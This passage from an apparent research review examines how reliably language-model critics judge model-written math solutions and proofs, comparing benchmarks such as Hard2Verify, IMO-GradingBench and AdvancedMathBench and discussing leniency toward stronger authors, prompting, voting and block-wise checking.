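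Similarity between author and critic may also matter. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that critics accept more wrong solutions from authors whose solutions resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, while Llama-3.1-8B does not, so resemblance as well as strength may contribute to the gap between 68% and 17%. The fall across nearly all critics is better evidence that strength matters, because most of them don't share a developer with the strongest authors.

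### A real loss of discernment or a shift in scores

A critic could miss more errors by strong authors for two reasons. It may be less able to tell their correct solutions from their wrong ones, or it may rate all their solutions more highly because even the wrong ones are well organised and fluent. In the second case, a stricter standard would recover the lost accuracy.

Iyengar tested this with 19 reward models, which give a solution a numerical score instead of a written critique. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote the solutions to problems from MATH-500, a sample of high-school competition problems. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 reward models passed the 70B model's wrong solutions more often than the 8B model's. Iyengar then set a separate passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct solutions would pass. With these scores, only 9 of the 19 reward models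 passed the 70B model's wrong solutions more often, as expected by chance.

The stronger author seems to have raised these reward models' scores for right and wrong solutions alike. The test covers only one pair of authors from one family, neither close to the frontier, but the results of Zhou and colleagues are compatible with the same explanation. In a simple version of it, a critic forms an overall impression of each solution and accepts everything above a cutoff, and the impressions of correct and flawed solutions follow two bell curves of equal width. If the critic accepts 85% of a weak author's correct solutions and rejects 68% of the flawed ones, the centres of the curves are 1.5 standard deviations apart. If both curves then move up by the same amount, until the critic rejects only 17% of the flawed solutions, it will accept 99.3% of the correct ones. In the fifteen-model grid, acceptance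 of correct solutions did approach 100% for the strongest authors.

When acceptance is that close to 100%, a small difference in the rate implies a large difference in how well the critic separates good solutions from bad ones, so we can't tell from the published rates which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the critic gets worse if the supervisor doesn't adjust the cutoff. In the bell-curve example, its balanced accuracy falls from 76.5% to about 58%.

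Adjusting the cutoff also requires solutions already known to be correct. Iyengar had these for each author, but someone supervising a new and stronger model would first need a set of its solutions that they could grade reliably. A critic that gives only a verdict has no passing score to adjust, though changing the wording of its prompt has a similar effect. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, a prompt that enforced strict step-by-step grading brought the acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most critics, but it also made them reject many valid ones.

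Automatic code tests allow no such adjustment, and they show the effect clearly. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of short programming tasks. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's success rate and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. Every model faced the same tests, and persuasive writing could not affect the results, so strong models must have made errors that the tests did not cover.

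### The effect among newer models

The author models in the fifteen-model grid date from 2024 and early 2025, and most answered without long reasoning. Two results suggest that the effect of author strength extends beyond such models. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reasoned at length as critics, they still rejected fewer flawed solutions by stronger authors. Their rejection rates seem to have ended up moderate, whereas the other critics' rates often became very low.

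The other result comes from Pandit and colleagues, who had three frontier models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judge the steps of one another's solutions to olympiad problems. All three identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest, more easily than errors by the other two. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled nearly every step as correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. Experts had labelled each step, so faulty answer keys and lucky final answers can't explain the difference. But with only three models writing solutions, other differences between them, such as how much detail they write out, could matter as much as strength.

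### What this means for filtering solutions

If critics catch fewer of a strong author's mistakes, filtering solutions through a critic should help weak authors most. Zhou and colleagues tested this by discarding every solution that GPT-4o rejected and measuring what share of the rest were correct. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points ahead of Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points ahead afterwards. The gap shrank because GPT-4o removed so many of the smaller model's errors.

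On the same problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time on its own and 95.4% after GPT-4o had filtered its solutions. The critic reduced the share of wrong answers from 6.2% to 4.6%, about three quarters of the original rate. Qwen3-4B is the stronger author here, although it has fewer parameters than Gemma2-9B. The author's ability to solve problems is what matters for a critic, and size is a poor guide to that ability.

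### How much a stronger critic helps

On average across all problems, critics that solve more problems are also better at judging solutions, and the relationship is nearly linear. Lu and colleagues also found that judging accuracy tends to rise with solving accuracy across 21 models and nine sets of tasks. But the results differ greatly between easy and hard problems. The table gives approximate figures from Zhou and colleagues for individual critics in three ranges of difficulty.

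| Average pass rate of the problems | Critic | Problems it solves itself | Balanced accuracy as a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | A weaker model | 50% | 70% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | nearly 100% | about 10 points apart |

On problems of medium difficulty, a model's balanced accuracy in judging solutions rises steadily with its solving ability (correlation above 0.9). Even on these problems, the gain is modest among the strongest solvers, where a solve rate 30 points higher goes with judging accuracy only 5 points higher.

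On hard problems, balanced accuracy rises at first as critics get stronger, then levels off. Over the wider range from 0.1 to 0.3, it stays near 65% however strong the critic is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that none of their critics was strong enough for its ability to make a visible difference, since the best of them solved only about 60% of these problems. If so, the plateau is weak evidence about a critic that could solve nearly all of them. The problems are also classed as hard based on these fifteen models, and a current frontier model would solve many of them easily.

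Using final answers as ground truth may itself flatten the curve, so part of the apparent limit on critics could come from the scoring. If half of the solutions with right answers contain an error, as in the hardest subset of ProcessBench, then a critic that caught every error would reject that half and every solution with a wrong answer. Its TPR would be 50% and its TNR 100%, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Another critic could score higher by ignoring the reasoning and checking only the answers.

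On easy problems, critics that solve nearly everything still differ by about 10 points in judging accuracy, so solving ability alone cannot explain how well they judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's wrong answer to the problem about primes, even though its critique of Llama-3.1-8B shows that it could solve the problem. These results do not settle whether a critic needs to be able to solve a problem to judge it.

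A stronger critic also adds less when the author is strong. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B to filter solutions. The gap between the two critics narrowed as the authors improved, because both accepted more of the flawed solutions. With the strongest authors, filtering with either critic raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points.

More recent critics have scored higher on difficult mathematics. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compares six models from late 2025 and early 2026 on human-graded, model-written olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the fifteen-model grid, which used different problems and authors, but they make it unlikely that 65% is a fixed limit for hard problems.

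In this comparison, the frontier models' advantage was mostly in catching errors. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected valid ones. Accepting flawed proofs is also the mistake that becomes more common when the author is strong.

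## Critiques of olympiad proofs written by frontier models

Most of the models that wrote solutions for the fifteen-model grid were well behind the frontier, and the researchers judged those solutions only by their final answers. Hard2Verify contains solutions by stronger models, with expert labels for every step. Pandit and colleagues released it in October 2025 and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

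The researchers took 80 problems from ten recent competitions. Almost half of the problems came from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without tools. After the researchers removed unsuitable outputs, 200 solutions remained, with 1,860 steps in total. Of these solutions, 78.5% are to open-ended problems, which have no short final answer to check.

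The 52 annotators could consult the official solutions. They took an average of 90 minutes to grade each solution and another 63 to review it, which came to over 500 hours in all. The published rates imply that 42 solutions were correct throughout and 158 were flawed. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of errors.

The annotators marked a step as failed if it relied on an earlier error, even if the step itself was sound. A proof that omits a case may contain no false line, so in those proofs they marked the step that draws the conclusion as failed.

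Under this rule, the 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps, an average of nearly five each. A critic that overlooks the original error will probably also accept the steps built on it, so one oversight can lead it to misjudge several steps.

### Scores on the three tasks

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics, six of them PRMs. Each critic labelled every step of a solution as correct or incorrect, and the researchers counted it as passing the solution only if it labelled every step correct. With a separate prompt, they asked the language models to name the first wrong step. The table shows eight of the critics, and the last is a PRM.

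| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1, steps | Balanced F1, whole solutions | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8% | 15.3% | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
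| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The weak models fail by marking nearly every step as correct. Llama-3.3-70B accepted correct steps 4 percentage points more often than GPT-5 did, but rejected wrong steps almost 70 points less often. When asked for the first error in each of the 158 flawed solutions, GPT-5 identified it in 99 and Llama-3.3-70B in two.

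Llama-3.3-70B's balanced F1 on the same task was 58.0 in ProcessBench but 2.5 in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM on ProcessBench, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The PRM figures are less certain than the others because Pandit and colleagues chose each PRM's threshold using 100 solutions from their benchmark, and the Qwen PRM's rates are consistent with being calculated from only 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions.

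PRMs can also be too strict with whole solutions, because one low step score is enough to reject a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% of correct steps but only 55.6% of correct solutions.

Even GPT-5 often rejected a flawed solution without finding its first error. It marked at least one step as wrong in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it marked was the true first error in only about 107. In the other 41 or so, it either marked a sound step as wrong or missed the first error and marked a later step.

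The wording of the request also affects the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 for finding the first error was 52.5 when it was asked for the first incorrect step, and 62.8 when it was asked to label every step and the first one it marked wrong was taken as its answer. The gain comes from correct solutions, since Gemini accepted 34 of the 42 when labelling every step but only 22 when asked for the first incorrect one. It could answer that there was no error, but being asked to find one may still make a critic more likely to object.

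Labelling every step did not help all critics. The score of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Prompts also do not carry over reliably from easier tests. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou and colleagues prompted the critic to be as critical as possible on ProcessBench. The same prompt did not improve Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on Hard2Verify, so they had to use another.

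### Why critics miss so many errors here

In the fifteen-model grid, models did not consistently reject a smaller share of flawed solutions when the problems were harder. The low rejection rates on Hard2Verify therefore need another explanation, and two are likely.

The first is that stronger models wrote the solutions, which did lower rejection rates in the grid. The results for gpt-oss-120B are consistent with this. It rejected about 99% of the flawed olympiad solutions in ProcessBench, which were written by open models from 2024, and 80% of the flawed solutions here. Some of the drop may come from the test conditions, since the ProcessBench run used a strict prompt, reference answers and a vote over eight critiques.

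The second is that the labels concern reasoning instead of answers. In the grid, every flawed solution had a wrong final answer, so a critic could reject most of them just by comparing answers. An open-ended proof has no final answer to compare, so a critic that misses the gap in the argument has no other reason to object and accepts the proof. One could test this by comparing the critics' scores on the 43 solutions to short-answer problems with their scores on the other 157.

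The strict labelling rule, which counts inherited errors separately, lowers the step scores but cannot explain most of the models' failure to catch errors. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 43.7% of wrong steps and 58.9% of flawed solutions, so it does better when scored on whole solutions, where inherited errors don't count separately. But Llama-3.3-70B rejected only 16.5% of flawed solutions.

### Which errors were hardest to catch

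Hard2Verify had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge the steps in one another's solutions and their own. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, were the easiest to catch. Gemini's were the hardest, although GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct. A model's success rate is therefore not enough to predict how hard its errors are to find. Gemini's mistakes may be subtler, or its writing may make them harder to notice.

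Gemini was also lenient towards its own work. It accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of its own errors than of those made by either other author. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps somewhat more often, but it was worse at catching Gemini's errors than its own.

These comparisons use only one solution per problem from each of three authors, so small differences between authors may be due to chance. The mix of authors also affects the overall scores. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 68 of the 158 flawed solutions, and a test with only the two stronger authors would probably have been harder for every critic.

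### A flaw that a critic accepted

Seed-OSS-36B missed a typical gap in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to an algebra problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. Gemini showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at one value of the variable, then treated them as equal everywhere and matched their coefficients.

This inference is invalid. For example, x² + 1 and 2x both equal 2 when x = 1, but their coefficients differ. To prove that two polynomials of degree at most d are identical, one has to show that they agree at d + 1 different points. The annotators noted that the equality held at only one point, so the coefficients did not have to match. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the generalisation.

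Every calculation in such a step can be correct, so a critic that checks only the algebra may find no error. It also has to check whether the result proved is as general as the one used later. The same critic also accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that handled one case of a problem about a real number α but ignored another.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes two ways in which gpt-oss-120B accepted proofs with similar flaws. In one case it repeated the invalid reasoning and approved it. In the other, it supplied a missing argument itself, then accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. A critic that can fill a gap may therefore be less likely to report it.

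### Longer reasoning and repeated votes

Critics did better when they reasoned for longer. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 on steps from 61.5 to 74.6 and the smaller gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% relative to its score at low effort.

Majority voting, by contrast, barely changed the score. Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 critiques per solution from gpt-oss-20B at low effort and took the majority label for each step from groups of 4 to 16 critiques. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so spending longer on each step helps more than several quick readings.

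There is also a statistical reason. A majority vote removes occasional mistakes but reinforces frequent ones. Suppose a critic notices a certain error in 30% of its readings. If the readings are independent, a majority vote over 15 of them will catch the error only 5% of the time. Rejecting the faulty step if the critic objects in any of eight readings will catch it 94% of the time. But if the critic also has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound step in each reading, the same rule will reject that step 34% of the time.

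In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter rule to Hard2Verify. They ran GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from 2026, eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if it was marked wrong in any run. Under this rule, the model found around 90% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5 had found in a single reading, but it also raised additional false alarms. It raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof when it first rewrote the proof as self-contained blocks and checked each block separately.

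### Agreement with human graders

Two other collections of proofs from 2025 show how closely models agree with human graders. In the first, models agreed with the graders almost as often as two people agreed with each other. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models, mostly of problems from high-school competitions, including the IMO. Thirteen judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five critics matched the human label on a test set of 292 proofs.

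| Critic | One critique | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a critic that rejected everything would score 64%. GPT-4.1 did worse than that.

Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both marked. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p ≈ 5%. A perfect critic would then match a single human label about 95% of the time. GPT-5 matched 89.3% of the human labels, which by the same reasoning implies an error rate of about 6%, close to that of one judge.

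This estimate assumes that GPT-5 and the judges make unrelated mistakes. They may overlook the same subtle errors, in which case both error rates are higher than they seem. For much of the project, the judges saw o4-mini's list of possible issues. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the lists had made the judges agree more often with o4-mini and found no significant difference.

The results on the second collection are much less favourable. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with expert grades from 0 to 7. Internal Google DeepMind models wrote the proofs for 30 problems, which range in difficulty up to the hardest IMO level. The critics saw only the problem and the proof, and chose one of four labels: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0).

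The most accurate critic, OpenAI's o3, chose the right label for 54.0% of the proofs, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO chose correctly for 50.2%. Its grades were the closest to the experts', but still differed from them by an average of 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

The results differ from those on the Open Proof Corpus partly because the critic must also judge how serious a flaw is, and it can misjudge this even when it is right that the proof is flawed. The problems are also harder, and the labels near the top of the scale are difficult to tell apart. *Hyperagents* (2026) examines this difficulty for ProofAutoGrader, a grader that Luong and colleagues built from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader recognised 91.7% of the fully correct proofs but also labelled 98 of the almost correct ones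 as correct.

Luong and colleagues nevertheless report correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 between ProofAutoGrader's scores and human scores. These figures compare each author model's average score over 30 problems, and averaging cancels much of the error in single grades. If each grade is off by about 2 points at random, an average of 30 is off by only about 0.4. ProofAutoGrader can therefore rank models well even if it often misgrades single proofs, but a supervisor deciding whether to trust one proof needs that proof's grade to be accurate. ProofAutoGrader also had a reference solution and grading guidelines.

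### How newer models score

Models from 2026 agree with human pass/fail decisions on most IMO-GradingBench proofs when they have a reference solution. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass and tested five critics on 200 of the proofs. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

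A critic that fails every proof has a kappa of 0, however often it happens to be right.

| Critic | Agreement with the human decision | κ |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 84.0% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 |
| Fails every proof | 71.5% | 0 |

The differences among the top four are within the margin of error, and gpt-oss-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs at about a hundredth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.7. The cheap models probably did as well as they did because the critic can compare the proof with a correct reference solution. Without references, the smaller models in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* were up to about 10 percentage points behind the frontier models. In Grayzel's test, the frontier models were also slightly better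 at ranking the proofs by quality.

Even with references, the critics passed some flawed proofs. Grayzel ran the three cheaper models on all 1,000 proofs and tried two rules for combining their verdicts. Under a majority vote, the models passed 91.2% of the proofs that humans had passed, but humans had failed about a quarter of the proofs the models passed. Requiring all three models to pass a proof lowered that share to about one in seven, but the models then passed only 77.7% of the proofs that humans had passed.

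Dekoninck and colleagues found that reference solutions made little difference to critics' accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-5 scored 89.3% without a reference and 89.0% with one, and no critic gained more than 5 percentage points. References seem to matter more when the critic has to give a grade.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors by hand into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences between grades more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76 on the resulting 48 proofs. No model tested reached 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

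Most grading errors gave proofs too many points. Even with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 48 proofs, and inserted errors may differ from those that models make themselves. However, an otherwise polished proof with one damaged step is close to what a strong model writes when it fails.

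People who run evaluations still check the model critics' work. For the 2026 USAMO, the team at MathArena, a platform that tests models on new competitions, used a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the jury had detailed marking schemes and that the team then reviewed every solution by hand.

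## Critiques of graduate and research-level proofs

University-level proofs are harder to critique than olympiad proofs. They rely on published theorems, so the critic has to notice when a proof applies a theorem where it does not hold. They also omit routine steps, so the critic has to judge which omissions are acceptable.

AdvancedMathBench, released in July 2026, tests critics on 888 model-written proofs at this level. Kong and colleagues took the problems from course exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a contest for university students. A proof counts as invalid if experts found a fatal error, meaning one that breaks the overall argument, but not if they found only recoverable errors, such as slips in notation.

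The table shows six of the eleven critics, scored first on the verdict alone and then on the verdict together with its reasons.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
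| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0% | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |

When the reasons must be sound, GPT-5.5's score drops 11 points, to the level of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that has the highest score of the eleven models at 65.1. Nearly all of the loss comes from invalid proofs. The critics' scores on valid proofs hardly change because there is no fatal error to explain.

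Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof but also most of the invalid ones. Its balanced F1 for verdicts was 54.4, slightly better than the 50 expected from a coin flip. gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. It rejected 38.7% of the invalid proofs, whereas it had rejected most of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Those tests used different prompts and solutions written by different models, so harder mathematics is not the only possible reason for the drop.

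Yet gpt-oss-120b also compared the critics' reasons with the experts' analyses, and when it did, it nearly always agreed with human experts. Recognising an error that an expert has already described is evidently much easier than finding it.

### Missed errors and needless objections

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs. Of these, 66% had a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument or a false claim. Another 22% had a structural error, meaning the argument was incomplete or referred incorrectly to an earlier step. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, accepted 251 invalid proofs, 84% of which had errors of these two kinds.

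Some indirect evidence suggests that critics miss reasoning and structural errors more often than other errors. The shares above don't prove this, because such errors may simply be the most common ones in the test. But when Kong and colleagues had the two models write proofs, these errors caused only 30% of GPT-5.5's failures and 56% of Intern-S2's. In many of the other failed proofs, the model misread the problem or pursued the wrong goal, which a critic can notice by comparing the proof with the question. These proofs are only loosely comparable to those in the critics' test, which were selected differently.

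GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It objected to omissions that mathematicians conventionally allow, equivalent ways of stating a result, and harmless choices of notation. Most of its wrongful rejections are therefore disagreements about how much a proof has to spell out, and a prompt that states the expected standard might prevent some of them. Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs, but it accepted more than twice as many invalid ones as GPT-5.5 did.

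### Doctoral-level problems

Kong and colleagues separately analysed 91 of the proofs, which answer 31 doctoral-level problems. The models also had to write their own proofs for these problems. The table compares the critics' results on the 91 proofs with their results on the whole set. A rejection counts only if the critic's reasons were sound.

| Critic | Valid accepted, all proofs | Valid accepted, doctoral | Invalid rejected, all proofs | Invalid rejected, doctoral |
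|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 81.5% | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 99.5% | 39.1% | 41.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.3% | 95.9% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 35.0% | 47.2% |

GPT-5.5 accepted far fewer of the valid proofs at this level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's acceptance rate also fell, but by less. The lenient critics still accepted nearly all of the valid proofs, which changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8's balanced F1 was 63.3 on the doctoral-level proofs, compared with 58.0 for GPT-5.5.

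The sample is only 91 proofs, of which about 46 were valid, judging by the published rates. With so few proofs, chance alone would typically shift GPT-5.5's acceptance rate by about 6 percentage points and its rejection rate by about 7. The true margins are somewhat wider because several proofs answer the same problem. The 9-point rise in rejections could therefore be due to chance, but the 26-point fall in acceptance is too large for that.

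In the fifteen-model grid, critics accepted fewer correct solutions to harder problems, partly because they compared the solutions with their own wrong answers. Most proofs have no final answer to compare, which may be why the lenient critics show no such drop here. GPT-5.5's drop probably has more to do with its strictness, since advanced proofs leave out more steps and so give it more to object to. An inability to follow the mathematics is a less likely cause, because GPT-5.5 wrote more valid proofs for these 31 problems than any other model in the comparison.

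All of these rates depend on how Kong and colleagues chose the proofs. They had Intern-S2 judge each candidate several times and kept those on which its verdicts were inconsistent. They measured the inconsistency by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of verdicts that accept the proof. H is 0 if all verdicts agree, 0.54 if they split seven to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The selection removed proofs that were obviously sound or obviously broken, so critics would probably score higher on an ordinary sample.

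### What experts found in research proofs

The First Proof project tests models on questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten such questions in *First Proof* (February 2026) and later published their own solutions with comments.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, used those comments to sort the models' failures into four kinds:

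- The proof cites a paper or lemma that does not exist.
- It presents an unproved claim as established knowledge.
- It solves an easier problem in place of the one set.
- It carries out each local step correctly but never shows that the steps fit together.

A critic can detect the first kind by looking up the reference, but the other three have no reference to check, and the proof can seem complete.

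Martin Hairer's question is an example of the second kind. The question is whether a probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a certain shifted version of itself, meaning that both versions give probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is that it is not. The model asserted that the measure is equivalent to a simpler Gaussian one, called this a fundamental result, and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. The assertion is false in three dimensions, the case Hairer asked about. A critic that checked only whether each line follows from the last would find no fault after the first step.

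The fourth kind appeared in an answer about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. The model proved that the surface can be smoothed near every corner, but it never checked that the separate smoothings agree where they overlap.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then tried two automatic checks on eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for three of the questions. None was sound. The first check looked up 22 citations, matched 16 to papers online and did not confirm that any were fabricated. The second searched for claims marked by phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then used a small model to judge whether the proof depended on each claim without supporting it. All five claims it flagged were real faults, but they came from only four of the eight proofs.

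In the other four, the unsupported step came without any such phrase. One proof applied a real theorem in a setting it does not cover. To catch this, a critic has to know the theorem's conditions and compare them with the problem. Eight proofs by a mid-range model are a small sample, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee identified the faulty steps by their own reading.

The second round of First Proof provides stronger evidence because specialists refereed the proofs as they would for a journal. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 referees assessed 39 proofs by four AI systems. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems.

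The referees repeatedly found that the proofs were meticulous in the routine parts but brief at the hardest steps. Some of these steps relied on unspecified "standard arguments", and others on papers that did not contain the result. The amount of detail in a proof is therefore a poor guide to its soundness, and a critic that checks every line with equal effort will spend most of that effort on the routine parts, where errors are least likely.

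The referees flagged missing or faulty references in at least 23 of the 39 proofs produced by the four systems. Three of the systems were harnesses, software that calls a model many times and has it check its own work. The harnesses tried to verify their references, but Abouzaid and colleagues still saw many failures. Three proofs of one result closely followed a published paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and two of them did not cite it. A critic that judges only correctness would not report these omissions, because they did not make the mathematics wrong.

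### Checking a proof in self-contained blocks

Formal proofs are easy to check partly because every lemma states exactly what it assumes and what it concludes. Pseudo-formalization, the method that Barkallah and colleagues applied to Hard2Verify, gives a proof this structure but keeps it in ordinary language. It has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in words.
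2. The model checks each module separately. It asks whether the argument establishes the conclusion, and takes for granted the conclusions of any other modules that the argument uses.
3. Another call to the model decides which of the objections are serious enough to count.
4. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

One solution to a 2024 IMO problem shows how the method helps. The solution proved that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative, but a later lemma relied on all the nonzero elements of S having the same sign. That does not follow, since {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewriting put the earlier result directly beside the faulty argument, and the critic rejected the lemma.

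The rewriting seems to help even without the separate checks. When Barkallah and colleagues had the model grade the rewritten proof in a single reading, it did better than when it graded the original. Checking the original proof one step at a time worked less well than the full method, so dividing the proof into pieces does not explain the whole gain. When rewriting, however, the model may repair a gap without reporting it or introduce a new error. An optional step compares the two versions and corrects any differences.

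Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench to test the method on research mathematics. It uses 100 papers from 2023 to 2025 that their authors later corrected, with 109 known errors in total. One author admitted that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that it was no longer clear whether the paper's main result was true. The critic gets the uncorrected paper and has to identify the faulty lemma or theorem.

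GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs, whether it read the papers normally or in blocks. When it read in blocks, it found more of the errors and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. On Hard2Verify, the same model missed about 10% of the wrong steps in eight runs. The research papers are harder and longer, but the two figures also measure different things, because many of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify follow from an earlier error, while most of the papers have a single known error.

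The model also flagged several places per paper that matched no correction. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed, so the test gives only an upper limit on false alarms. The share of errors found may be too high, because a critic gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection is mistaken, and it may have seen the corrected papers in training.

A third test requires the critic to explain what is wrong. Barkallah and colleagues took 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof on which the referees had agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The referees had identified 24 errors. The critic was GPT-5.5, which could search the web to check definitions and cited results.

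| Method | Errors found, one run | Objections that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 54% | 76% |
| Block method | 66% | 77% |

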